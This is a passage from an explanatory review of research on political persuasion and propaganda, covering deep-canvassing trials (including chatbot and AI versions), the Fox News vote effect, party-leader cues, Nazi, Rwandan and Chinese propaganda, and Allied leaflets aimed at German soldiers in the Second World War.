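Most of the well-measured attempts that succeeded gave people a story or fact that was new to them, or told them where their own party's leader stood. Few changed which candidate people voted for. Outside ballot measures and primaries, the best evidence comes from a method of conversation called deep canvassing, the spread of the Fox News channel, and research on party leaders.

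### Deep canvassing

A deep canvasser talks with a voter for about ten minutes, exchanging personal stories without judging the voter's opinions. The method became famous through a 2014 study in the journal *Science*, which reported that a short conversation could lastingly change opinions on gay marriage. *Science* retracted the study after its first author admitted falsifying details, including about how he had collected the data. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had uncovered the problems while trying to repeat the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016).

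*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) describes the procedure. The canvasser arrived unannounced, then asked for the voter's view on a policy and the considerations on each side. In conversations about unauthorised immigrants, canvassers then told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. If the voter said something hostile, the canvasser showed interest and did not object. Canvassers corrected misconceptions and explained their own position only near the end.

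The theory behind this is that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image, because changing their minds means admitting a mistake and can feel like being manipulated. A story is harder to argue with than a claim, and a listener who does not criticise is less threatening.

Broockman and Kalla published their own trial in 2016. In Miami, 56 canvassers talked to voters about transgender people. The county had recently outlawed discrimination against transgender people. The researchers followed 501 people who had answered the door, some to a canvasser discussing transgender people and others to one discussing recycling. The conversation about transgender people raised ratings of them by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and an effect on acceptance remained three months later.

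The evidence on support for the law itself was less convincing than the evidence on attitudes. The first two surveys found no difference in support. The survey at six weeks found a difference of 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, but the researchers had added a definition of "transgender" to the question. They had recorded their reasons for the change before running that survey.

Kalla and Broockman's three later trials were much larger, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. One took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 elections, while Donald Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. Each of the 2,374 people canvassers reached had either the full conversation, a version without the stories, or a brief chat on another subject. The full conversation raised the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported from 29% to 33%. Its overall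 effect on policy views and prejudice was 0.08 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd, and lasted at least four months. The version without stories kept the facts and arguments but had no detectable effect.

The stories seem to explain the difference, but the full conversation also averaged 11 minutes, compared with five for the shorter version, so the extra time could account for some of it.

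The other two trials were again about attitudes towards transgender people. In one, canvassers who only showed and discussed a video of a transgender woman describing her experience did about as well as those who also exchanged their own stories. The other used phone calls, and its effect was half as large, at 0.04 standard deviations. In both trials, the effects persisted after people watched an opposing advertisement.

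Kalla and Broockman warn that a campaign would need a very large number of these conversations to move public opinion noticeably. The method can also fail, as a similar canvass on abortion did.

### The story or the listening?

Researchers have since tried to find out which of deep canvassing's techniques matter. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, separated three kinds of storytelling that earlier trials had combined. Their results support "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experience of someone from the group facing prejudice. Asking voters to recall a parallel experience of their own, which had been central to the Miami conversations, seems to matter less.

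*Listen for a change* (Santoro et al., 2025) tested whether listening to people makes them easier to persuade. Professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effects lasted five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about the conversation, but it did not make them easier to persuade.

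This undermines the half of the original theory that concerns listening. Listening may still help a canvasser keep a reluctant voter at the door, which a trial with recruited participants would not show. But once someone is in the conversation, the story appears to account for most of the persuasion.

If so, the persuader may not need to be a person. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the scripts from the original study on transgender people for a chatbot. It detected what each person was talking about and replied with suitable messages and stories the researchers had written in advance. According to the University of Chicago's *Response Adaptive Experiments*, the team used Facebook Messenger in spring 2023, collected more than 5,000 survey responses and found that the conversations could change attitudes even when people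 knew they were talking to a machine.

The chatbot's estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after adjustment, but they may not reflect persuasion, because the treated and control groups dropped out at different rates. If people who disliked the chatbot's message were more likely to leave, those who stayed would look persuaded even if nobody had changed their mind. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore also calculated how large or small the effect could be under different assumptions about the people who dropped out, and the range includes zero.

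A trial with a modern language model gave a clearer result. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues assigned 1,108 Americans to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, and a difference of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale remained five weeks later. Attitudes changed most when the participant had no experience of immigration to share and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely factual exchanges did not predict change. The researchers did not randomise which conversations contained a story, so the link between stories and attitude change is only a correlation, but it fits the trials with human canvassers.

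### Fox News and the vote

Partisan television is the best-documented case of a persuader changing votes for president. Fox News, a conservative cable channel, launched in October 1996, and cable companies added it town by town. By November 2000, it was available in about 20% of American towns. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan used results from 9,256 towns to compare how the vote changed between the 1996 and 2000 elections in towns with and without the channel. The comparison would be misleading if cable companies had added Fox mainly where voters were already turning Republican. But once the researchers adjusted for other differences between towns, availability seemed largely a matter of chance.

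Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns with Fox News. Even the lower figure is about twice what a presidential candidate gains by airing 1,000 more television advertisements than the opponent.

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the estimate depends on who counts as a viewer. Suppose Fox adds half a point to the Republican vote in a town where half the voters would have voted Republican anyway. If the channel's arrival leads 20% of voters to watch it, the persuasion rate is 5%. If only the 4% who watch regularly count, the rate is 25%. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, they settle on a baseline of 4% to 8%.

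Martin and Yurukoglu used a different source of chance variation, Fox's position in the cable line-up. People flicking through channels come across low-numbered ones more often, so Fox draws more viewers where the local cable company happened to give it a low number. In the 2017 version of their study, they estimate that watching an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican vote among those viewers by 0.3 percentage points in 2008. They also built a model of how people choose news and respond to it, which implies that Fox added about 6 points to the national Republican vote that year. The second figure is much less certain, because it extrapolates from the effect of a few minutes' viewing to the effect of having the channel at all.

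DellaVigna and Kaplan left open whether the effect would last. It would fade if viewers learned to allow for the channel's slant, but they might keep taking the coverage at face value. The large estimate for 2008 suggests that it did not fade, though Fox also had a far bigger audience by then.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Neither study shows what Fox's viewers learned or which opinions changed. Broockman and Kalla investigated this in 2020 by paying regular Fox viewers to watch CNN, a rival channel much more critical of President Trump. They found suitable households through data from internet-connected televisions, according to Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers. They randomly selected some of the viewers who were willing to switch and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September. Participants had to pass quizzes on the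 programmes to get the money, and they answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

The 763 people in the experiment were mostly committed conservatives who watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that those paid to watch CNN averaged 5.8 hours of it a week. Three days after the payments ended, they were more supportive of voting by mail than the unpaid group and less likely to think Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. They were also more likely to believe that if Trump made a mistake, Fox would not cover it.

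Their politics changed much less. Trump's rating fell by 3 points on a thermometer scale, but trust in his opponent, Joe Biden, did not rise. The experiment had no detectable effect on how people voted, and their views on policing, race and climate change hardly changed. They had learned from CNN while still distrusting it, and they did not come to like it any better.

Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that each channel leaves out news that embarrasses its own side. That month, by their count, CNN spent about ten times as many words as Fox on Trump's failure to protect people from COVID-19, and regular Fox viewers had not heard much about it.

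Two months after the payments stopped, most participants had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions. Broockman and Kalla argue that partisan channels continually renew their viewers' beliefs, which would explain both why the effects faded and why Fox has a lasting influence on votes. That is plausible, but people may also have forgotten what they saw on CNN. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a group that stopped watching both channels.

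### Following the leader

Party leaders can change their supporters' opinions much more easily. Voters usually agree with the candidate they support, but this alone does not show whether they chose him for his policies or adopted his policies because they liked him. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to see which opinion changed first. During the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. People who learned where their preferred candidate stood tended to adopt his position, and few voters switched to the candidate who already agreed with them.

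In an experiment reported in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Both statements were true, because Trump had taken both positions at different times. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they heard was his. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservatives followed him most readily. The conservatives did so even when his position was liberal.

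Some participants may have been expressing loyalty to Trump more than a considered view of the policy. The method also does little to help a campaign win over the other side, because endorsements from distrusted politicians can backfire.

### What the successes have in common

The table compares these cases on five features that might explain why persuasion works.

| Case | Sustained attention | Trusted source | New information | Weak prior beliefs | No rival message |
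|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep canvassing | About ten minutes | No, a stranger | A personal story | No | No |
| Arrival of Fox News | Yes | Probably, for many viewers | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Fox viewers watching CNN | Yes, for pay | No | Yes | Mixed | No |
| A party leader's position | No, one sentence is enough | Yes | Yes, where the leader stands | Often | Usually, in experiments |

A list of successes cannot show what caused them, since failed attempts may have had the same features, as the abortion canvass illustrates. Experiments that varied one feature at a time provide stronger evidence.

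The best-supported explanation is that persuasion succeeds when it gives people new information. Fox viewers who watched CNN changed their minds mostly about matters that CNN covered and Fox did not, and in Broockman and Kalla's 2020 survey experiments, more informative messages about candidates persuaded more people. But when canvassers went door to door to discuss immigration, facts and arguments had no effect without a story. Counting the story as new information, because voters had already heard the facts but not the story, would stretch the term to cover almost anything that persuades.

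There is also good evidence, mainly from studies of little-known candidates, that persuasion is easier when people's prior beliefs are weak. Weak beliefs are not essential, though, because deep canvassing slightly shifted firm opinions about immigrants.

Trust in the source matters a great deal when the message is just an endorsement, but less when the message has content of its own. CNN changed the beliefs of people who disliked it, and in the trial by Santoro and colleagues, canvassers who made a better impression were no more persuasive.

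The effects of deep canvassing lasted through a hostile election campaign, so persuasion can evidently survive a rival message. None of these trials compared results with and without opposing messages, so we can only guess whether the effects would have been larger without them.

The idea that spending more time with a message makes it more persuasive is also mostly conjecture, though people do have to notice it. Watching about 23 hours of CNN lowered Trump's rating by only 3 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* included, among its methods, a single generic message written by a language model, and Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that long conversations with a chatbot seemed to work no better than one basic argument.

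## How far did the propaganda of dictatorships change beliefs?

Propaganda by dictatorships has changed beliefs, but mainly those of children and of people who already leaned toward the regime. No study has found that it came close to controlling what a whole population believed, even where the state owned every newspaper and radio station. Far more people obeyed these states than were convinced by them, and an outsider can easily mistake obedience for belief.

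The evidence on propaganda in dictatorships is weaker than the evidence on election campaigns. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to live under a dictatorship, and people who do live under one have good reasons to lie to interviewers. Studies mostly rely on accidents of geography, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal, or on surveys taken long after the regime fell.

### Nazi propaganda before the monopoly

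Paul Lazarsfeld began the Erie County study after seeing how much influence Hitler seemed to have gained through propaganda. Yet the Nazis won their major electoral victories in opposition, when the state kept them off the radio and often shut down their newspapers. The party relied heavily on public meetings. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speeches, and March 1933, Hitler appeared in public 455 times, before a combined audience of at least 4.5 million. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, and many historians have taken that rise as proof that the propaganda worked.

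Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether Hitler's appearances increased the Nazi vote, using election results from about 1,000 counties and cities. They compared how the vote changed between elections in places within ten kilometres of an appearance and in similar places he had not visited. The party tended to send him to populous areas and, once he began flying to events in 1932, to places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated each county's chance of a visit and matched counties with similar chances. They left out the immediate neighbours of places he visited, because people there might have attended the speech or heard about it.

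Most estimated effects were no larger than 1% of eligible voters in either direction, and hardly any differed clearly from zero. Larger crowds and repeated visits made no consistent difference. Between the elections of 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its biggest gains, the estimated effect of a visit was negative.

The presidential runoff of April 1932 was the exception. President Paul von Hindenburg, who had won 49.5% in the first round to Hitler's 30.1%, used an emergency decree to limit campaigning for the second round to six days. Hindenburg did not campaign himself, while Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances, as many as five in a day. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*, the speeches added one to two percentage points to his vote in the areas where he held rallies. The gain was far too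 small for him to win, but it fits the idea that propaganda works best when nobody counters it.

Like the trials of campaign contact, the study measures only a marginal effect. If Hitler's reputation as a speaker won votes in visited and unvisited counties alike, comparing them would not reveal it. Selb and Munzert think national press coverage is unlikely to have spread the effect to unvisited counties, since most of it was hostile and the party's own national paper sold few copies. They accept that the speeches may have brought in money and members.

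Newer research, by contrast, suggests that Nazi marches changed votes. Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues studied two marches through Hamburg in April 1932, with 13,000 participants in all, in *Going Viral* (2025). They took the routes from police records and followed 622 voting precincts through six elections. The Nazi share of the vote rose by almost 2 percentage points more along the route than in the precincts least exposed to the marches. The gains came in areas where the party ended up strong. In areas where it was weak, the marches seem to have lost it votes.

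Caprettini and colleagues also report that the effect spread between neighbourhoods whose residents mixed with each other. They estimate that this spread accounts for up to half of the total effect. They measured mixing by whether the 1918 influenza epidemic had struck two neighbourhoods at the same time, but such neighbourhoods may also have resembled each other in ways that affected their politics in 1932.

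These results conflict less than they seem to, because a march that wins votes on some streets and loses them on others will barely change a county's total. When Selb and Munzert used municipal data for the 1930 election, their estimates for the Nazi vote were also positive near the venue and faded with distance. But Hamburg is one city, and a march of thousands may affect people differently from a speech.

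### Radio before and after January 1933

Radio allows a more direct test of what a monopoly adds, because the same transmitters first served the Nazis' opponents and then the Nazis. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and four colleagues used the location of the transmitters and the way radio waves weaken with distance to estimate how well each area could receive the signal. They then compared Nazi support in areas with better and worse reception.

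Before 1933, political news on the radio favoured the government, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear it. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the Nazis took over the broadcasts. By the election of 5 March, five weeks later, radio was helping them. In the following years, it also helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

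These later effects depended on where people lived, even though the Nazis had a monopoly on broadcasting. Their broadcasts encouraged antisemitic acts most in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced support for the Nazi message in places with little such history.

The change in 1933 was very fast, but it is not clear how much of it was persuasion. By March the Nazis were using the police to suppress their opponents. They did this in areas with and without good radio reception, so suppression cannot by itself explain the difference between those areas. However, listeners also learned from the radio who was now in charge, which gave both opportunists and frightened people a reason to comply. Joining the party and denouncing a neighbour are poor measures of belief because people could do either out of opportunism or fear.

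Russian television had a similarly uneven effect in Ukraine's 2014 elections, according to Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas (2018), who compared areas with and without its signal. It raised the pro-Russian vote on average, mostly by persuading people who already leaned towards Russia, but to some extent it put off those who leaned strongly towards the West.

### What children kept

The best evidence that a dictatorship implanted lasting beliefs comes from people who went to school under the Nazis. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which about 5,300 Germans in 264 towns and cities answered seven questions about Jews. They classified respondents as committed antisemites if their answers scored 6 or 7 out of 7 on each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly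 to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims for gain.

About 4% of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth put the gap between the 1930s group and everyone else at 5.8 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 3.9 points when they compare the group only with other people born before 1950, many of whom had also grown up under the Nazis. The 1930s group's average score across all seven questions was also 0.35 points higher than the rest of the sample's average of 3.15 out of 7.

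People born in the 1920s, who were teenagers or young adults under the regime, also had more hostile views on average, but the men were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suspect that many of the most fanatical had died in the war, since young enthusiasts often volunteered for the Waffen-SS, whose units suffered heavy losses. In support of this, they find that fewer men of this age survived to be surveyed where there had been more antisemitic activity.

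Under the Nazis, teachers worked racial ideology into the whole curriculum, and children had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to race. Yet about nine in ten of those born in the 1930s did not hold committed antisemitic views when interviewed. The persuasion rate calculated from the adjusted figures suggests that Nazi upbringing made committed antisemites of roughly 6% of those who would not have become so anyway. This assumes that everyone in the group was exposed and that 3.6% would have become committed antisemites regardless, and it leaves out people whose views became only somewhat more hostile. Still, it is remarkable that an effect of this size was visible half a century after the regime fell, since most campaign effects fade within weeks.

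Voigtländer and Voth credit the schools more than radio or cinema, because local differences in exposure to the media explained little of the pattern. They had to infer this by elimination, because every German child had the new curriculum and there was no comparison group. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation at a similar age, and the age pattern alone is not enough to separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of schooling.

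Existing prejudice also mattered. Between 1890 and 1912, several small parties ran for parliament mainly on hostility to Jews. Roughly a century later, nearly 8% of respondents were committed antisemites in the third of districts where these parties had done best, compared with a little over 2% in the third where they had done worst. Families passing down their views could explain much of that difference without any Nazi influence. But Voigtländer and Voth find that the increase in antisemitism among people who grew up under the regime was greatest in districts that had supported the antisemitic parties, so Nazi teaching seems to have magnified local prejudice.

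### Where Nazi propaganda failed

The historian Ian Kershaw reached a similar view from very different material in *How Effective Was Nazi Propaganda?* (1983), where he criticized most studies for assuming that the propaganda had succeeded. He drew largely on the regime's secret reports on public opinion, which officials wrote to find out what people said when they thought it was safe to complain.

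Kershaw argued that propaganda worked where it could build on values and prejudices people already had. The cult of Hitler was its great success, because many Germans already wanted a strong leader who would restore national pride, and his early victories seemed to confirm the message. Propaganda did much worse when it contradicted what people could see for themselves. It did not persuade workers that class differences had disappeared, win over devout Catholics when the party attacked their church, or make the public enthusiastic about war in 1939. As defeats mounted after Stalingrad, fewer people believed the official news.

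On antisemitism, Kershaw thought propaganda had produced widespread indifference to the fate of the Jews more than active hatred. The survey results are more consistent with this view than they might seem. A regime can carry out terrible crimes without convincing the majority if it makes fanatics of a minority and leaves most other people unwilling to object.

Secret reports can also mislead, because informants could exaggerate discontent to seem useful or play it down to please their superiors, and nobody sampled the population systematically. Kershaw's account is a historian's judgement about which messages people believed, and it doesn't measure how many people they persuaded.

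### Radio and the genocide in Rwanda

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority, in about three months. The radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi, whom its presenters referred to as cockroaches. An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders of inciting genocide, and RTLM became the standard example of propaganda that turns ordinary people into killers.

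Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence in the Rwandan genocide was caused by radio propaganda. Rwanda is very hilly, and a hill between a village and a transmitter can block the signal. He compared villages within the same small administrative area, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception depended largely on which hills happened to stand in the way. He measured violence by the number of people later prosecuted in each village. In total, about 77,000 were prosecuted for organised violence, mostly as militia members, and 432,000 for individual crimes.

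Villages with complete RTLM coverage had 62% to 69% more people prosecuted than villages with none. But few villages differed that much, and a typical difference in coverage (one standard deviation) meant 12% to 13% more people prosecuted. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide to the station, or 10% of the total.

His figures imply that RTLM accounts for about 22,000 of the 77,000 people prosecuted for organised militia violence, or about 29%, but only about 7% of those prosecuted for individual crimes. Most of the effect on the militias, some 16,000 people, came from villages whose neighbours could hear the station. This suggests that the broadcasts reached a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

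The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that RTLM started the violence or drew in most of the killers. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he examined who could hear the broadcasts, when they aired, what they contained and what perpetrators said in interviews. He concluded that the station was not a primary cause of the genocide and that its effects depended on the situation. In a 2019 version of the study, he accepted that it set off some attacks, especially in and around Kigali, the capital.

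The two accounts disagree less than is commonly thought. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, nine-tenths of the perpetrators would have taken part without RTLM, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that radio drove the genocide. Straus accepts that radio had some effect, and Yanagizawa-Drott cites Straus's interviews as part of his evidence for recruitment in person.

A more serious objection is that radio reception measures who could have heard RTLM, not who did. If few villagers had working radios or chose the station, some other difference between villages must explain the link between reception and prosecutions. Yanagizawa-Drott's best reply is that reception of Radio Rwanda, whose content was much less extreme, had no significant effect on prosecutions. He also found higher mortality where RTLM reception was better, using a separate survey of about 2,400 households, so the result does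 not depend only on prosecution data. The estimate for individual crimes is less secure because it passes only a looser test of statistical significance.

FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, published a re-test in which adding radio reception to a statistical model barely improved its predictions of the violence. FIRE concedes that this does not prove the broadcasts had no effect. The test is also weak, because reception could have caused a tenth of participation and still barely helped predict which villages were the most violent, if population, local leadership and the number of Tutsi residents mattered much more.

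Even if the 10% figure is correct, it does not show how many people RTLM persuaded to hate Tutsis. The broadcasts also told listeners that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that it expected people to take part. Someone who joined in to loot a neighbour's house, or because refusing seemed dangerous, may have acted on the broadcasts without changing his opinion of Tutsis.

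### China and the demand for uncensored news

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Yuyu Chen and David Yang, 2019) tested whether removing censorship changes people's minds, in an 18-month field experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Some students received free software for getting past the state's internet controls. Free access alone changed little. Nearly half of those given the software never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

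Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some of the students with access to read foreign news, for example with paid quizzes whose answers they could find there. These students kept reading after the encouragement ended. They learned more about events the government had censored, came to trust the government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. Their earlier views had depended partly on not reading such news, though they had shown little interest in it before the encouragement.

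This evidence is unusually good because the researchers randomised both access and encouragement and could see what students read. Students in Beijing may be easier to persuade than older people, and those who had just been paid to read a newspaper might have felt some pressure to agree with it. Such pressure is a less likely explanation because the changes persisted. The students passed on little of what they had learned, so a government can tolerate quite a few citizens who get round its controls.

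In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang proposed an explanation for why the Chinese state produces so much propaganda that few people seem to find convincing. He argued that by filling screens and classrooms with stilted slogans, and making people sit through them, a government can show that it has the resources to crush dissent, even if nobody believes the slogans.

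Huang surveyed Chinese university students and found that those more familiar with official political messages were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was stronger and were less willing to take part in dissent. The messages may not have caused this, since cautious students may have studied harder for their compulsory politics classes. He therefore ran survey experiments, published in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018). Crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government, so it would have looked like a failure if he had measured only that, but it also made them less willing to protest.

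Other Chinese propaganda does persuade. For *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (2022), Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao showed more than 6,800 people in China nationalist clips from television dramas, state newscasts and state-backed social media accounts. The clips made viewers more hostile to foreigners for up to a week. They did not improve viewers' opinion of the government's performance or reduce their willingness to protest. A drama about a past invasion can stir up feelings most viewers already have, but people can judge the government's performance partly from their own lives.

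Mattingly and colleagues later showed Chinese government messages to people in 19 countries. The share who preferred China's political model to the American one roughly tripled. That is a huge effect by the standards of campaign research, but participants watched selected messages in a survey and answered straight away. Many also probably had no firm opinion about China's system beforehand.

### What a monopoly adds

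The earlier example of the uncertain voter illustrates how much a dictatorship could gain by silencing the opposition. Ten messages that a policy deserves 80 out of 100 would move her rating from 20 to about 75. If she also heard ten equally credible messages that it deserves 20, her rating would end up at about 49, which is 26 points lower.

Repetition alone is weaker evidence. If the voter realises that all ten messages come from the same ministry, she should treat them as one and move only to 50. Experiments on repeated false statements show that people do not discount repetition this carefully. But a censor gets the full benefit only if he hides his work, and citizens who know that the state controls the news have a reason to discount all of it, including the parts that are true.

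Controlling schools gives a state a different advantage, because young children have few existing opinions that a message must overcome. The state can also teach them for years, with a teacher's authority behind every lesson. This may be why the German survey found such lasting effects, even though adults were so hard to persuade about matters they knew from experience.

Fear can produce the behaviour a regime wants without changing what people believe. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen described how Syrians under Hafez al-Assad repeated official claims that hardly anyone could have taken seriously, including that he was the country's "premier pharmacist". By making people act as if they believed, the government showed each of them that everyone else would comply too. Threats may also explain some of the influence usually credited to Hitler's oratory.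 Where he appeared before the 1930 election, turnout was about 2.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and the Communists seem to have lost the most from this. Selb and Munzert link this to the violence that often accompanied Nazi events.

Fear also makes it hard to find out what people under a dictatorship believe. A Chinese student may praise the government to an interviewer because he admires it or because he is afraid to criticise it. Voigtländer and Voth avoided that problem by using surveys taken in democratic Germany decades after the war. But by then respondents had reason to hide antisemitic opinions that most of their neighbours condemned, so Nazi schooling may have had a larger lasting effect than the surveys could detect.

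## What did the Second World War show about propaganda aimed at soldiers?

Allied propaganda seems to have turned few German soldiers against Hitler or the war, but it probably made surrender easier for men whose units were already falling apart. The evidence for this comes mostly from interviews with prisoners, which are much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The US Army also ran experiments on its own recruits, and found that propaganda films taught them a good deal about the war but didn't make them keener to fight.

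### Leaflets, loudspeakers and false radio stations

*Psychological operations*, which the Allies called psychological warfare, are the military use of leaflets, broadcasts and other messages to influence enemy soldiers or civilians. A US Army report, *Psychological Warfare in the European Theater of Operations* (1945), defines the main mission as destroying the enemy's fighting morale at the front and at home. Propagandists at the front had an easier task than a political campaign. They wanted to make soldiers lose heart and surrender rather than convert them to a cause, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Leaflet for Black American Soldiers*.

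The Allies dropped millions of leaflets on German troops every week. The best known was the safe-conduct pass, an official-looking document that told Allied soldiers to treat the bearer well. The Allies modelled it on Russian leaflets and dropped one version from September 1944 to March 1945, according to Goucher College's *Insert 32*.

Herz (1949), who was the chief leaflet writer at Allied headquarters, explains in *Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* how his team improved the pass by questioning prisoners. By the sixth printing, they had put the German text above the English and changed the colour from green to red, which was easier to see on the ground. They had also added General Eisenhower's signature, then printed his name in full because Germans could not read the handwriting.

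Prisoners also taught the writers to leave out facts that nobody would believe. One leaflet about Allied prison camps, sent to Italy, showed a camp orchestra and prisoners playing billiards. It was all true, but prisoners refused to believe it and laughed at the idea of eggs for breakfast. Herz's team threw the whole shipment away. In later leaflets, the writers conceded that being a prisoner was no fun but said it was better than being dead.

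Loudspeaker crews, some of them in tanks, told cut-off soldiers how to surrender safely. Britain also ran radio stations that posed as German. The most famous, Soldatensender Calais, mixed dance music and accurate news with items meant to lower morale. Propagandists call material that disguises its source "black" propaganda, while "white" propaganda admits its source.

Herz thought that most Allied black propaganda was naive. One leaflet, supposedly by dissident Germans, showed a foreign labourer with a naked German woman. It was printed in four colours, so soldiers could easily guess that it hadn't come from a secret press in Germany. Herz believed that such fakes damaged trust in the honest leaflets. He wrote honest leaflets himself, so he was not a neutral judge, and his argument applies only to fakes that soldiers saw through.

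### Believing the leaflets and fighting on

The classic study of how German soldiers responded to propaganda is *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), by the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz. Schramm reprinted much of it in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1954). Shils and Janowitz drew on interrogations of prisoners and argued that men kept fighting mainly because of their *primary group*, the few comrades they lived beside and the junior officers who looked after them. They wrote that Nazi convictions sustained the army "only to a very slight extent" (quoted in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016).

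The leaflets reached their audience. In Normandy, up to 90% of prisoners said they had read one, yet German morale was high and resistance stiff. Over the whole western campaign, usually 60% to 80% of prisoners had seen one. Radio reached fewer combat troops because few of them had sets, although soldiers in the rear listened more.

Many soldiers also believed what they read. Shils and Janowitz describe a study of 150 prisoners who had fought stubbornly before their capture in October 1944. About 65% had seen leaflets, and most of these said they believed them. Some forty explained what they meant. Five said the leaflets had helped them and their comrades to surrender. Seven had believed the leaflets but felt powerless to act on them, and eight thought no decent soldier would desert. The other 22 said events had proved the leaflets right, but implied that this had mattered little to them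 in battle.

Zaller's two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, therefore need a third, which is acting on it. A soldier can accept that the war is lost and still stay in his trench, because leaving would mean abandoning his friends or risking being shot by either side.

Interrogators also asked prisoners which leaflet themes they remembered:

| Theme | Late Dec. 1944 | Early Jan. 1945 | Late Jan. 1945 | Early Feb. 1945 |
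|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and good treatment through surrender | 63% | 65% | 59% | 76% |
| Military news | 15% | 17% | 19% | 30% |
| Germany's hopeless strategic position | 13% | 12% | 25% | 26% |
| Attacks on German leaders | 7% | 5% | 4% | 8% |

The Allies devoted a great deal of space to attacks on German leaders, but hardly any prisoners remembered the attacks. The samples were small, between 60 and 135 men, and left out prisoners who could not recall any theme. The men had also just surrendered, so they had good reason to be thinking about surrender. The figures are better evidence of what caught soldiers' attention than of what changed their behaviour.

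### Why political appeals failed

Shils and Janowitz thought that most soldiers paid little attention to anything beyond their immediate surroundings. In September 1944, only 5% of 634 prisoners said they worried about anything beyond personal or family problems, although more than half doubted that Germany would win. That December, interrogators questioned 140 men captured about a week into Germany's last great offensive in the west, and only 35% had heard of it. Among 53 actual and potential deserters in the Mediterranean, just one gave a political reason.

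Herz adds that political attacks could do harm. Many Germans who thought the war was a mistake, or even a crime, still resented the enemy insulting Hitler. Early Soviet leaflets told soldiers to overthrow him, which no private at the front could do. Austrian Communists who had worked on this propaganda described a bitter fight in which political officers insisted on a revolutionary message. Herz believed that the leaflets strengthened German morale. That is one propagandist's judgement, but it resembles the later finding that endorsements from distrusted politicians can backfire.

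Herz preferred to aim propaganda at potential waverers, men who had given up hope of victory but would never call themselves deserters. He rated one plain leaflet the second most successful combat leaflet, after the safe-conduct pass. It praised the German soldier's courage and blamed his defeats on a shortage of tanks, aircraft and artillery. The back explained how to surrender and what prisoners could expect, including good food, hospital care and letters home, but the writers left the decision to the reader.

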